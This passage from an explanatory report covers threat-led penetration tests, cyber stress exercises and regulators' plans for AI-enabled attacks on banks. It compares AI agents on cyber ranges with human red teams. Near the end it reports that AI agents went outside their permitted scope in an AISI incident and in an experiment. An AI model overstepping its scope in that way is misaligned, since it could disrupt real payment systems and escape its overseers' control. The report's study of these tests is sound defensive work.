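During the attack, the testers report to the control team and the authority at least once a week. They can try another route if a defence blocks them, but they need approval to change the plan. If they discover a critical vulnerability, the firm can fix it immediately.

Testers who get stuck can receive a leg-up, such as a login or information about a system, if the control team and the test manager agree. The testers plan likely leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, so that they don't spend most of the 12 weeks at the first obstacle. Leg-ups should not include direct access to a flag or involve switching off security controls.

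Leg-ups matter because each stage of an attack depends on getting through the one before. Suppose an attack has three stages and the testers have an even chance of getting through each one they attempt. Without leg-ups, they would reach the third stage in only a quarter of tests, and the firms in the other tests would learn nothing about their innermost defences. With leg-ups, every test can cover all three stages.

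Testers who capture a flag after a leg-up haven't shown that an outsider could have captured it, since the outer defences may have held. They therefore have to list any leg-ups in their report.

The defenders may detect the testers before the 12 weeks are up. This is a good result for the firm, but it could end the test early, so the control team looks for a way to continue without telling the defenders about the test. As a last resort, it can tell them and have them work with the testers for the remaining time.

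The control team may also have to suspend the test if the testers come across a real intruder. Otherwise the firm might mistake the intruder for a tester, or a tester for the intruder.

### Replay, reports and repairs

The control team tells the defenders about the test once the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached, by what routes and with what help. The defenders then write their own report, matching what they saw and did against the testers' actions. This can show, for example, that nobody followed up an alarm that went off on the second day.

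Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and defenders go through it together step by step. The testers explain what they could have done with more time, and the defenders can ask how a particular trick worked. They also hold a joint exercise where they can discuss other attacks or try parts of the plan that the testers never reached.

The firm then writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, who will fix it and by when, and the risk of leaving it alone. The test has no pass or fail result. Under DORA, the firm receives an attestation confirming only that it carried out the test according to the rules, which it can receive even if the testers captured every flag. In the UK, the regulator follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

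### What 13 tests found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run financial infrastructure. Most of the weaknesses it describes are basic:

- Some firms had not installed security updates or had set up their systems inconsistently.
- Passwords were weak, or staff kept them in spreadsheets and shared folders.
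- Accounts had more rights than they needed, which helped the testers move from system to system.
- Some networks lacked barriers between critical systems and the rest.
- Monitoring tools were poorly tuned and missed early signs of an attack.
- Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

The wholesaler's intruder relied on two of these weaknesses, a stored password and an overly permissive setting. Large financial firms evidently make the same mistakes. The NCSC adds in the review that the criminal group Scattered Spider has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords, so criminals as well as testers exploit the last weakness.

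The review reports 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. This isn't a count of vulnerabilities. The review doesn't give the number of failed tactics, so it can't show how often the firms' defences worked. It also doesn't report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

The firms did better on threat intelligence, meaning how well they gather and use information about attackers. Their scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores were self-assessments, though in CBEST an outside provider reviews the evidence for them. A firm may also know about an attack method without being able to stop it.

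The regulators see more than the public does, including scores for each firm's ability to detect and respond to attacks. They publish anonymous findings so that the whole UK financial sector can use the lessons, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). Publishing each firm's weaknesses could help attackers, especially before the firm had repaired them.

Ranking firms by their results would also mislead, because each faces different scenarios, testers and leg-ups. A firm could improve its rank by choosing an easier test. But without even anonymous totals for each weakness, outsiders can't tell whether the sector is improving from year to year.

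### What the result measures

A TLPT measures how well one firm keeps attackers out, notices those who get in and responds to them. ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* quotes a speaker who expected CBEST to give a "direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand the attacks that matter most for financial stability. The ECB more cautiously calls its tests snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. This caution seems justified, since three scenarios cover only a few routes into a large bank, and a careless change the week after the test could open another.

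The result is much weaker evidence of an attacker's general ability. If the testers capture every flag, they may be exceptionally good, or the bank may be poorly defended. To tell which, several teams would have to attack the same bank under the same conditions. A bank can't arrange that, because its defenders learn from the first attack and repair the weaknesses it exposed.

For the same reason, a bank that holds off a human team can't assume it would hold off an AI agent. The agent might set off more alarms than people would, but it might also try routes that a small team wouldn't have time for.

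### Cost, rarity and the choice of testers

The ECB gives cost as a reason for testing only every three years or so. DORA's rules require an outside team to have at least three testers. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a professional, three people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would cost about $86,000. That excludes planning, threat intelligence, reports and the bank's own staff time. The real price is probably well above this, because DORA also requires experienced testers and insurance.

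Supervisors have tried to limit the cost by requiring tests only from firms important enough to justify them. Authorities in different EU countries can recognise the same test, so an international bank needn't repeat it in each country. Companies in the same group that share systems can take a joint test. Firms that use the same outside supplier can take a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems. This lets supervisors examine a weakness that would expose several firms at once. But the ECB advises keeping the number of participants small, because such tests can become very complex to organise.

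The tests' rarity is harder to defend, since even a 12-week attack every three years covers only about 8% of the time. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, quotes Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, who calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments". Hunt says many of the weaknesses in the 2025 review have appeared for years, and he wants firms to combine outside tests with automated checks and better monitoring of repairs.

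Regulators test different firms from year to year, so the same weaknesses may recur because each new group makes the same mistakes, not because firms ignore their results. If so, the published lessons aren't reaching enough firms, or firms aren't acting on them.

Supervisors say that a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is only one part of a firm's testing. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, says that firms must also test critical systems at least once a year and after major changes. UK regulators introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring threat-led testing to more firms. The Bank of England also urges firms to deal with the causes of their weaknesses, not just the examples that testers find.

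These replies partly answer Hunt's criticism, since yearly tests can catch a missing update or a weak password. They are less likely to show whether the defenders would notice a patient intruder, which is the rarer test's purpose. The three-year gap between those rarer tests is also long given the pace of AI progress. A bank tested in spring 2024 and not due again until 2027 would have had no such test while models went from struggling with beginner-level tasks to the level of the two Astra models. UK regulators now plan to revise CBEST for frontier AI.

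The result also depends heavily on who carries out the attack. A weak team may miss a route that a better one would find, leaving the bank wrongly reassured. DORA's rules therefore require an outside team's manager to have at least five years' experience and the other testers at least two. Large banks cannot use their own employees as testers. A firm that can't find testers who meet every requirement may hire others, but it must take steps to reduce the added risk.

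Even good testers have favourite methods, so experience doesn't remove the problem. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, and its regulators will look more closely at firms that don't. But if different providers came to rely on the same AI model, they might follow similar routes, as the participants with AI did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Changing providers would then add less variety than the regulators expect.

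The firm also chooses and pays the testers, who may hope for more work. CBEST providers therefore have to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm has left out vulnerable systems, warned its defenders or pressed for a favourable report. This rule protects against deliberate manipulation, but not against testers who lack the skill to find a way in.

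## How do stress exercises trace one disruption through a whole sector?

A threat-led penetration test usually covers a single bank, and the testers stop before they do serious damage. A stress exercise assumes the damage has already happened and involves no real attack. A supervisor describes a severe but plausible disruption, such as a cyber attack that has corrupted payment records, and firms work out how they would cope. The supervisor then looks for effects that no firm could see alone.

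*Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) compares exercises by the Bank of England, the ECB and Denmark's financial supervisor. The authority running an exercise writes a scenario and may show firms a draft to check that it fits their systems. Over several months, the firms work out which services would stop, what they could still do by hand and how long recovery would take. The authority can then compare the answers of similar firms to spot any that look too optimistic.

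The ECB's test focused on individual banks. In this kind of exercise, each bank assumes that it has been attacked while the rest of the industry works normally. This keeps the exercise manageable with many banks, but it leaves out knock-on effects. The Bank of England studies the financial system as a whole, so participants in its exercises all face a disruption to the same market and discuss their responses in workshops.

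### Ten sound plans that fail together

Suppose a bank settles trades for ten investment firms. An outage leaves each firm £800 million short of what it expected to receive that day, and each plans to borrow the money from the bank, which can lend £5 billion in all. Each plan looks sound to the firm that wrote it, but together the firms need £8 billion, and only someone who sees all ten plans would notice the £3 billion shortfall.

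A firm that couldn't borrow might have to sell assets in a hurry or delay payments. Baudino cites a simulation by Kotidis and Schreft in which a cyber attack stops some banks from sending payments. Other banks then receive less than they expected and risk running short of money for their own payments.

Delays also pile up. If a system normally handles 100,000 transactions a day and can manage 120,000 at most, it can clear only 20,000 backlogged ones a day. It would need five days to recover from a one-day outage and five weeks from a week-long one. The Danish supervisor concluded from its own test that an exercise must cover enough time to show how the effects build up.

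### Wholesale settlement in the 2024 test

Settlement is the last stage of a trade, when the buyer gets the shares or bonds and the seller gets the money. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) describes a voluntary test in which firms could no longer trust their settlement data. Banks took part, and representatives of insurers and building societies modelled how the disrupted services would affect customers.

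The participants considered three versions of the scenario: a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed attack and a longer disruption. Once firms know that an attack caused the problem, they are more likely to disconnect from the affected firm to protect themselves. In a longer disruption, they may stop trading because they doubt that their trades will settle. The Bank would regard that as a market failing to function, but it hasn't published how many days of disruption might lead to it.

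The Bank groups the effects of a disruption into three types, and gives examples of warning signs and responses:

| Effect | Warning signs | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Firms can't provide services, or disconnect from each other | Process the most important transactions by hand |
| Financial | Borrowing costs rise, and trading volumes move outside their normal range | Lend to customers whose trades haven't settled |
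| Confidence | Firms hoard cash, demand more security for loans or leave the market | Give customers clear, coordinated information |

The effects can reinforce one another. In the example of the ten investment firms, a rumour that the bank had run out of money to lend could lead other firms to hoard cash, which would make borrowing harder for everyone.

Participants modelled the scenario well and had well-developed recovery plans, but most had a weaker grasp of how their own decisions could destabilise the financial system. Some chose not to process any transactions during the disruption, partly because manual processing would make the records harder to reconcile later, and partly because they thought rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some customers' payments.

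The FCA, which wrote those rules, disagreed. It said firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most to financial stability, and that sticking rigidly to the order of arrival was more likely to break the rules. If staff could process only 2% of a day's transactions by hand, working in order would use up that capacity on whichever arrived first. A penetration test would be unlikely to uncover this problem, because it lay in how firms had interpreted a rule.

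Lending had limits too. In the test, the banks that provided settlement services could offer credit, but they didn't know enough about their customers' finances to be sure they could meet demand in a longer incident.

The hardest decision was whether to disconnect. Disconnecting can stop an attack from spreading, but it also cuts off the connection that firms need for manual workarounds. The Bank of England suggests that firms find out in advance whether they could keep a reduced connection. Reconnecting can be slow because firms want an outside expert to confirm that it is safe.

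### How late a payment can be

An impact tolerance is the most disruption to an important service that a firm or authority judges tolerable. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, set one for payments in March 2021. It said the system should be able to make payments by the end of the value date, the day they are due.

Whether payments meet their deadline matters more than how many hours are lost. If the wholesaler owes a supplier £40,000 on Tuesday and its bank can't send payments from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., the money can still arrive that day, and the disruption stays within the tolerance. An outage of the same length that starts in mid-afternoon could delay the payment until Wednesday and exceed the tolerance.

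The committee revised the tolerance in 2023, partly because of the Bank of England's first cyber stress test. According to the Bank's *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (2023), the test reinforced the view that paying on time could sometimes do more harm than paying late. In its scenario, an attacker had changed payee details, so a bank that hurried to meet the deadline might have sent the wholesaler's £40,000 to a thief. The test also indicated that a bank might be unable to restore its service until an outside system it relied on had recovered.

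The revised tolerance keeps the deadline but allows for cases where meeting it may be impossible or undesirable. Firms must prepare for these cases and limit the harm to financial stability until the service returns. The exception is sensible, but it makes the tolerance harder to enforce, because a firm that pays late can argue that waiting was safer and nobody can test what would have happened if it had paid on time.

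In the 2024 test, most participants still lacked a mature understanding of the committee's tolerance. They also acknowledged that getting outside confirmation that it was safe to reconnect could take longer than the tolerance allowed. A bank could therefore miss the deadline even if it repaired its own systems in time.

Firms also set tolerances for their own important services. UK regulators gave them until March 2025 to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

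### From altered payments to a failed cloud provider

The 2022 scenario concerned retail payments, the everyday payments that people and businesses make. An attacker helped by a dishonest employee changed payment details at two firms at once. The firms discovered this outside business hours, when fewer senior staff would be available to make decisions.

Members of the public mainly need enough money to get by until their payments arrive, unlike the wholesale customers in the 2024 test, who needed large loans. The Bank therefore urged firms to prepare emergency cash and larger overdrafts. It also recommended writing customer messages in advance and checking that backup payment routes could handle the extra traffic.

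The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the third test, which began in April 2026. This time the disruption starts outside the financial sector, at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers:

| Test | Disruption | Main lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Altered details of retail payments | Limit the harm from late payments, and coordinate decisions and messages |
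| 2024 | Unreliable data in wholesale settlement | Put critical transactions first, and plan how to disconnect and reconnect |
| 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Due in summer 2027 |

All three tests are exploratory, so firms can't pass or fail. In 2022 the committee said this was because cyber stress tests were still new. Baudino adds that they produce no single number to judge a firm by. In a recession test, a supervisor can calculate how much capital a bank would have left and compare that with a minimum. That comparison isn't enough for a cyber disruption, because capital absorbs losses but can't restart a settlement system.

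A pass mark might also lead firms to answer less honestly. Firms already tend to assume they would meet their own recovery targets, according to Baudino, and they would have more reason to do so if a slow recovery meant failing. The Bank also wants participants to report effects it hasn't thought of, which they may do more readily if they won't be penalised for their answers.

The drawback is that a firm can take part, learn of a weakness and not fix it. Baudino reports that supervisors were not expected to directly assess the improvements firms made after the 2024 test, although they could use the findings in their other work.

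### The ECB's test of 109 banks

Participation in the Bank of England's tests is voluntary, but from January to July 2024 the ECB (2024) tested 109 of the banks it supervises directly, leaving out only a few for reasons such as restructuring. In its scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems.

Every bank answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. They had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, tell customers and the police what had happened, keep operating through workarounds and restore their data from backups. The ECB also had 28 banks carry out a real recovery of IT systems and provide evidence that it had worked, and supervisors visited them. The ECB assessed the other 81 banks, about three-quarters of the total, on their paperwork.

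The difference matters because a plan can contain mistakes that only a real recovery would expose. For example, a backup might be incomplete, or its password might be stored on the system that has failed. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that the ECB told banks to work on keeping services running after an attack, on their backups and on their scrutiny of outside suppliers. The ECB did not announce how many of the 28 recoveries succeeded.

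The results fed into the ECB's yearly assessment of each bank but did not change how much capital the ECB expected banks to hold. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a study by Abidi and colleagues, used confidential data on 109 large euro area banks to estimate that announcing the test raised investment in cyber security by about 45%, even without a financial penalty. Banks that had invested less than their risks and finances would predict increased their investment by about 80% relative to the others.

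The 45% figure is difficult to attribute to the test alone. The number of banks in the study matches the number that took the test, so the study apparently had no untested group for comparison. Banks were also reporting more cyber incidents in this period anyway.

The evidence on laggards is more persuasive. They might have caught up anyway, but those that received less attention from supervisors hardly changed. However, supervisors may have paid most attention to the banks with the clearest problems, which would also have had the most to fix. Increased spending also doesn't prove that a bank would recover faster.

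If the same pattern holds in the UK, the firms that most need to improve may be the least likely to act on a Bank of England letter unless a supervisor follows up.

### Live exercises in finance

Live exercises test how people react under time pressure. A firm that has months to complete a questionnaire can consult every expert it employs, but in a real incident it might have an hour, and the right expert might be on holiday.

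The UK financial sector's live exercise, SIMEX, simulated a long and widespread cyber attack in 2018. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* explains that participants spent a day responding in real time, then worked more slowly through the effects of a long outage at a major international bank. The 2022 exercise lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial.

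The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a more extreme scenario, in which an infrastructure failure required the whole sector to shut down and restart. Participants practised using the Sector Response Framework, the industry's arrangements for handling an incident together. Participants in that year's stress test warned that customer-facing staff might not know the framework existed, which suggests why such practice is necessary.

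The Bank has aligned its 2026 stress test with that year's SIMEX. Using related scenarios could help it see whether plans that firms had time to prepare would work when they have to act quickly.

### GridEx and the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, runs an exercise called GridEx every two years. Utilities across the continent respond to the same simulated crisis, and senior leaders then discuss it in a separate session.

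More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part in the 2023 GridEx VII exercise, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. They had to restore the grid after a severe simulated cyber and physical attack. Participants included gas and telecommunications companies and the US and Canadian governments.

Physical damage makes recovery harder than in the bank scenarios. A bank with good backups can restore its records from its own offices, but a utility may need to send crews to repair equipment. Those crews need working phone networks, which depend on electricity. The leaders' recommendations in 2023 included finding ways to keep voice and data communications working, better coordination between governments and industry, and improved arrangements for running energy markets during a long disruption, Daily Energy Insider reported.

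In November 2025, participation in the exercise rose by 48% to more than 370 organisations, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SecurityWeek quotes a NERC executive who said that 70% more small and medium-sized utilities took part and that Canadian participation had also grown, as earlier reports had recommended. Including small utilities is useful because they must coordinate with the same neighbours as large ones during a crisis, often with fewer staff.

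RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes an exercise scenario that combined a sporting event, drones and military threats. Exercises like this show whether organisations can work together when several things go wrong, but a high turnout doesn't mean participants would restore power faster.

### Several crises, several countries

The US securities industry also rehearses for several crises hitting the whole sector at once. In November 2025 its trade association, SIFMA (2026), simulated a category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a failure of financial infrastructure and a zero-day attack by a state. The overlap strained resources, and participants had to share information and make decisions well to keep operating.

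Disruptions like these do coincide. On 20 October 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected customers of several UK banks, and the leak that forced PHP's emergency release happened the same day. Nothing suggests that the events were connected, but a company that used both Google Cloud and PHP might have needed the same engineers to respond to each.

Cyber stress tests that span several countries face problems that more staff can't solve. Baudino notes that countries lack common methods for these tests and that confidentiality rules limit what authorities can share. She considers only modest cross-border exercises feasible for now, such as those in which G7 financial authorities practise communicating and coordinating their responses.

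### Suppliers that many firms share

The Danish supervisor's first test shows how an exercise can include a shared supplier. Four banks and three data centres took part. In the scenario, customers first saw the wrong amounts going into and out of their accounts, and the firms had to find the cause. Then an attack hit a company that provided critical IT services, and the banks lost key functions for at least seven days.

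The supervisor barred the banks from assuming they could restore the systems themselves. Without this rule, each bank might have written that it would be running again within hours, even though the repair depended on the supplier. The exercise also included the data centres, so the companies operating the technology could correct the banks' assumptions about it.

The outage of 20 October happened while the Bank of England was running its own test of a cloud failure. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, lists customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among those who reported problems. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, attributes the disruption to a power problem in one zone of Google's London data centre network. He notes that another bank, Monzo, had built a completely separate backup bank for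 such an event.

If Neely is right, the harm depended on how each bank had arranged its systems as well as on Google. A scenario that simply declares every service of every customer unavailable would hide those differences. Firms learn more if they have to work out which services would stop and what they could move elsewhere.

Since July 2026, UK regulators have directly overseen four cloud providers, including Google. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, reports that the Financial Policy Committee has also pointed to firms' shared reliance on common software components, telecoms, energy and the developers of the most advanced AI models. A supplier could disrupt many firms by shutting down a service as a precaution, even if no attack had succeeded.

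When a cloud provider repairs its systems after an outage, service can return for many customers at once, but when shared software has a flaw, each firm has to install the fix itself. An exercise based on a cloud outage may therefore show little about how a sector would cope with another PHP2Shell.

### Assuming the attack has succeeded

The ECB and the Bank of England both design their stress exercises to test response and recovery, so they assume the disruption has already happened. A bank with excellent defences starts in the same position as one with poor defences. The results therefore can't show how likely the disruption is, and the exercises don't directly use an AI model's score on a cyber range.

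The authority also decides how severe the scenario is. The Danish banks faced an outage of at least a week, and plans that work for a week might fail in an outage that lasts a month. The Bank of England lists ways to make a scenario harder, such as starting it near the close of trading, adding a volatile market or assuming that the first backup has failed. Firms can explore these changes without repeating the whole test, which helps them find the point at which a plan fails.

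An attacker in a written scenario can't respond to the firms' plans. A real intruder might still be inside a bank's network and interfere with its recovery, or attack another firm while everyone is busy with the first. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add advanced AI to its 2027 test. More capable attackers could make simultaneous attacks more likely, so the number of firms hit at once will be an important choice in that test.

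## How are supervisory exercises being adapted to frontier AI?

Financial authorities in the UK and the EU spent the second half of 2026 working out how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should change their exercises. They have published warnings, plans and instructions to banks. Neither the Bank of England nor the ECB has yet published results from an exercise built around an AI-enabled attack.

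### What authorities have done and what they plan

| Step | Who runs it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing forum | Bank of England | Running since July |
| Action plans from large banks | ECB | Banks' deadline was 31 October; the ECB will compare the plans |
| Guidance on managing cyber risk | UK regulators | Open for comment until 26 February 2027 |
| Exercise on simultaneous incidents | UK financial authorities | Due in December |
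| Revised CBEST | Bank of England | In preparation |
| Stress test with a frontier AI scenario | Bank of England | Planned for 2027 |

In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) announced work on AI scenarios for several kinds of cyber testing. UK Finance (2026) understood these tests to include CBEST, the Bank's threat-led test, and STAR-FS. The plans were firmer by 26 November, when the Bank published its next *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the 2027 stress test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to an AI-related disruption and restore their services. An exercise in December has the narrower purpose of testing how authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once, so it won't show how quickly a bank could recover.

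The forum brings together systemically important banks and infrastructure firms that have access to advanced models, along with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, members share their experience of using frontier AI for defence, and the resulting articles set no new requirements. One article, the Bank's *Frontier AI*, discusses how to design a harness that applies a model to cyber defence in a controlled way. The harness affects how much a model can do, so banks face a problem familiar to AI evaluators.

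The ECB has gone further by asking each large bank it supervises for an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The request came in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the banks' chief executives from Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board. The letter also suggests, but doesn't require, that banks check their preparations with exercises on fast, high-volume attacks, widespread break-ins through zero-days, and failures of suppliers or cloud services.

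To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. A new exercise would probably need many of the same specialists who install fixes and answer supervisors' questions.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is more general than the ECB's letter, which was published on the same day. The ESRB will reassess the threat every quarter and consider whether to reflect it in testing frameworks and future scenarios. In November, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) explored how AI and cyber security affect each other. The article appeared in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which is meant to raise awareness of systemic risks, so it doesn't change what banks have to do.

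### Faster attacks

The ESRB warns that a frontier model can now build a usable exploit in minutes or hours, a task that once took experts days or weeks. The Bank of England cites an AISI test in which GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert needed about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

Both comparisons concern one part of an attack. A whole intrusion takes longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, lasted 15.4 hours, which is still far shorter than the 12 weeks or more that human testers spend attacking a bank in a threat-led test.

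A bank could do well in a threat-led test even if it responds too slowly to stop an AI agent. Suppose an alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday. Testers who have spread their work over 12 weeks may have made little progress in those 62 hours, but an attack that takes 15.4 hours would be over by Saturday morning. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury have advised firms to consider automated defences that can work about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

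### More firms hit at once

The ESRB points out, in the note behind its warning, that the financial system copes with cyber attacks partly because they rarely succeed and seldom overlap. Even a moderate rise in the risk to each firm could make overlapping incidents much more common. If each of 20 banks has an independent 2% chance of a serious disruption in a given month, the chance that at least two are disrupted in the same month is about 6%. If the risk to each bank triples to 6%, the chance of an overlap rises to about 34%, nearly six times as high.

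Real banks aren't independent, because they share suppliers and software. The Bank's July report sets out three ways the threat could develop:

- In the best case, defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, but they face constant pressure to install fixes.
- In the middle case, large firms adapt well, yet an attack on a shared supplier, or its decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts several of them together.
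- In the worst case, known but unfixed weaknesses pile up, and suppliers may be unable to help all their affected customers at the same time.

The last possibility undermines an assumption that may go unnoticed in a bank's recovery plan, which is that a supplier's engineers will arrive within hours. Every other customer might expect the same. The Bank is asking whether some critical systems need stronger fallbacks, such as the ability to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in service that provides the minimum customers need.

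The ESRB's note has three scenarios, which differ mainly in who attacks and why. In one, criminals steal from smaller banks and crypto firms, and customers gradually move their money elsewhere. In another, states secretly spy on large banks and financial authorities while services run normally. In the most severe, a state shuts down payment and settlement systems. A stress exercise that begins with an outage would not cover the spying. A threat-led test suits that scenario better because it shows whether a firm's staff notice a quiet intruder.

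### Less time to install fixes

Software suppliers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and banks then test the fix before installing it. The ESRB warns that if too many critical fixes arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving known flaws unfixed and cutting back on testing.

The Bank expects firms to have to install fixes faster and more often in all three of its scenarios, including the best one. It cites several signs of the increase:

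- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.
- The security company Palo Alto Networks' May update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a usual month.
- By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers.

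These counts overstate the work that reaches a bank. A supplier can put many fixes into one update, and Anthropic had forwarded only 7% of its candidates. But a bank still has to test a large update, and it may receive several in the same week.

Rushing fixes is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. An AI-related disruption could likewise start with a rushed fix, without a successful attack, and this is the main operational worry in the Bank's best case. In her letter, Buch asks banks to consider procedures for emergency changes that keep systems stable, and to reflect them in their contracts with IT suppliers.

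### How AI developers build threat scenarios

AI developers need scenarios too, because a test score means little unless they can connect it to some kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published advice on building them. It suggests starting with the most severe outcomes and looking for them in past attacks, expert surveys and workshops. It says each scenario should name the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and that developers should state their assumptions, such as what skills and tools the attacker already has.

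They then look for the stages where AI would help most. In the earlier scenario, criminals reach the wholesaler's bank through a software supplier. If they already know how to send themselves money but can't get from the supplier's connection to the payment system, lateral movement is the obstacle, and a developer would want to know whether its model could remove it. The Forum recommends doing this kind of analysis in tabletop exercises, where people talk through an attack stage by stage, and updating the scenarios regularly as attackers change their methods.

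Finally, the Forum suggests that developers consider matching each scenario to particular evaluations, much as the Bank of England's "golden thread" links a threat, a service and a test step. But the link between scenario and evaluation can be weak. The Forum's example of a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. A good score is little evidence of whether the model could move through a bank's network unnoticed.

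The Forum starts with the worst outcomes for society, while a threat-led test starts with the attackers most likely to target one firm. A scenario suitable for deciding whether to release a model can therefore be too unlikely to justify 12 weeks of testing at a particular bank.

### Three methods side by side

| | Range test of an AI agent | Threat-led test | Stress exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A simulated network, usually small | One firm's live systems | The services of one firm or a whole sector |
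| Attacker | An AI agent, usually working alone | People imitating likely attackers | A written scenario |
| Defender | None, or automatic protection only | The firm's security staff, who don't know about the test | Staff who handle response and recovery |
| Starting point | Network access, sometimes a foothold | Set by the scenario, with leg-ups if needed | After the disruption has begun |
| Success criterion | The agent reaches its goal | Testers capture flags, but the firm can't pass or fail | Usually no pass mark; firms may compare their recovery with impact tolerances |
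| Published information | Named models, runs, successes and often costs | In the UK, anonymous lessons for the sector | The scenario in outline and general lessons |

Range tests and threat-led tests have similar goals. Testers at a real company might pursue a flag much like control of Zero Energy's research systems, and in both kinds of test nobody deliberately builds in a route to it. The starting points are also becoming more alike. AISI plans to test separately from outside Zero Energy and from a foothold inside it, which will distinguish breaking in from moving around inside, much as a record of leg-ups does in a threat-led test.

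The defenders are much less alike, since Zero Energy had no security team. A model's success rate on a range therefore doesn't measure its chance of getting through a threat-led test.

AISI publishes both failed and successful runs, so readers can calculate a success rate. The Bank's 2025 review of CBEST counted only successful tactics, but it described weaknesses in real firms, which tests on a simulated network cannot reveal.

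Stress exercises have the least in common with range tests, because they usually assume the attack has already succeeded, while a range tests whether it can. Neither a range nor an ordinary threat-led test shows how many firms would fail together. A pooled threat-led test of a shared supplier comes closer to showing this, but only for the firms that take part.

The NCSC connects the people who run these tests. It helped review Zero Energy's security design, contributed to the Bank's 2025 CBEST review and takes part in the Bank's forum. Checking that a design's defences are sound doesn't make the range a threat-led test, which would also need research into who might attack the organisation and how.

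### The case for connecting the methods

Each method leaves a gap that another could help fill, which is the argument for connecting them. Stress exercises assume a successful attack, so their designers need evidence about what attackers can do and how fast. Range tests provide some of that evidence. Range builders, in turn, need to know what real networks look like, and threat-led tests provide that information.

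The ESRB wants authorities to consider closer cooperation alongside existing tests, such as threat-led tests and cyber stress tests. Financial authorities already use cyber range results as evidence. The ESRB's note reproduces AISI's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. It reports that models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, while the newest could finish it.

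Supervisors can easily leave out test conditions when they cite results. The ESRB describes the range without mentioning that it had no active defenders, and warns that frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. The Bank of England used the same range results but explained that they didn't show reliable, undetected attacks on well-defended targets. In June 2026, the Bank's reading was better supported.

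Supervisors' findings could also help AI developers define their thresholds. One of Meta's thresholds is an automated takeover of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", for example one with every update installed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what best practice means. The CBEST review found that some large financial firms had missing updates and weak passwords, so a model could fall short of Meta's threshold and still break into a real bank.

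### Secrecy and danger to live systems

Secrecy limits how much the two sides can exchange. A detailed copy of a bank's network would make a range more realistic, but it would also be useful to an attacker. Anonymous summaries are safer but leave out most of what a range builder would need. Publishing a detailed scenario could also spoil it as a test, since it might end up in a later model's training data.

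The Bank's forum avoids some of this by letting firms talk in private. But its members are systemically important firms, and it focuses on defence. The ESRB is concerned about less well-equipped institutions, because the weakest firm can affect the stability of the whole system. Articles based on the forum's discussions may help smaller firms, though they probably can't include the most sensitive details.

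A more serious objection to using AI agents in threat-led tests is that a mistake could interrupt real payments. Agents went outside their scope in AISI's July incident, and so did most of the people who used an agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

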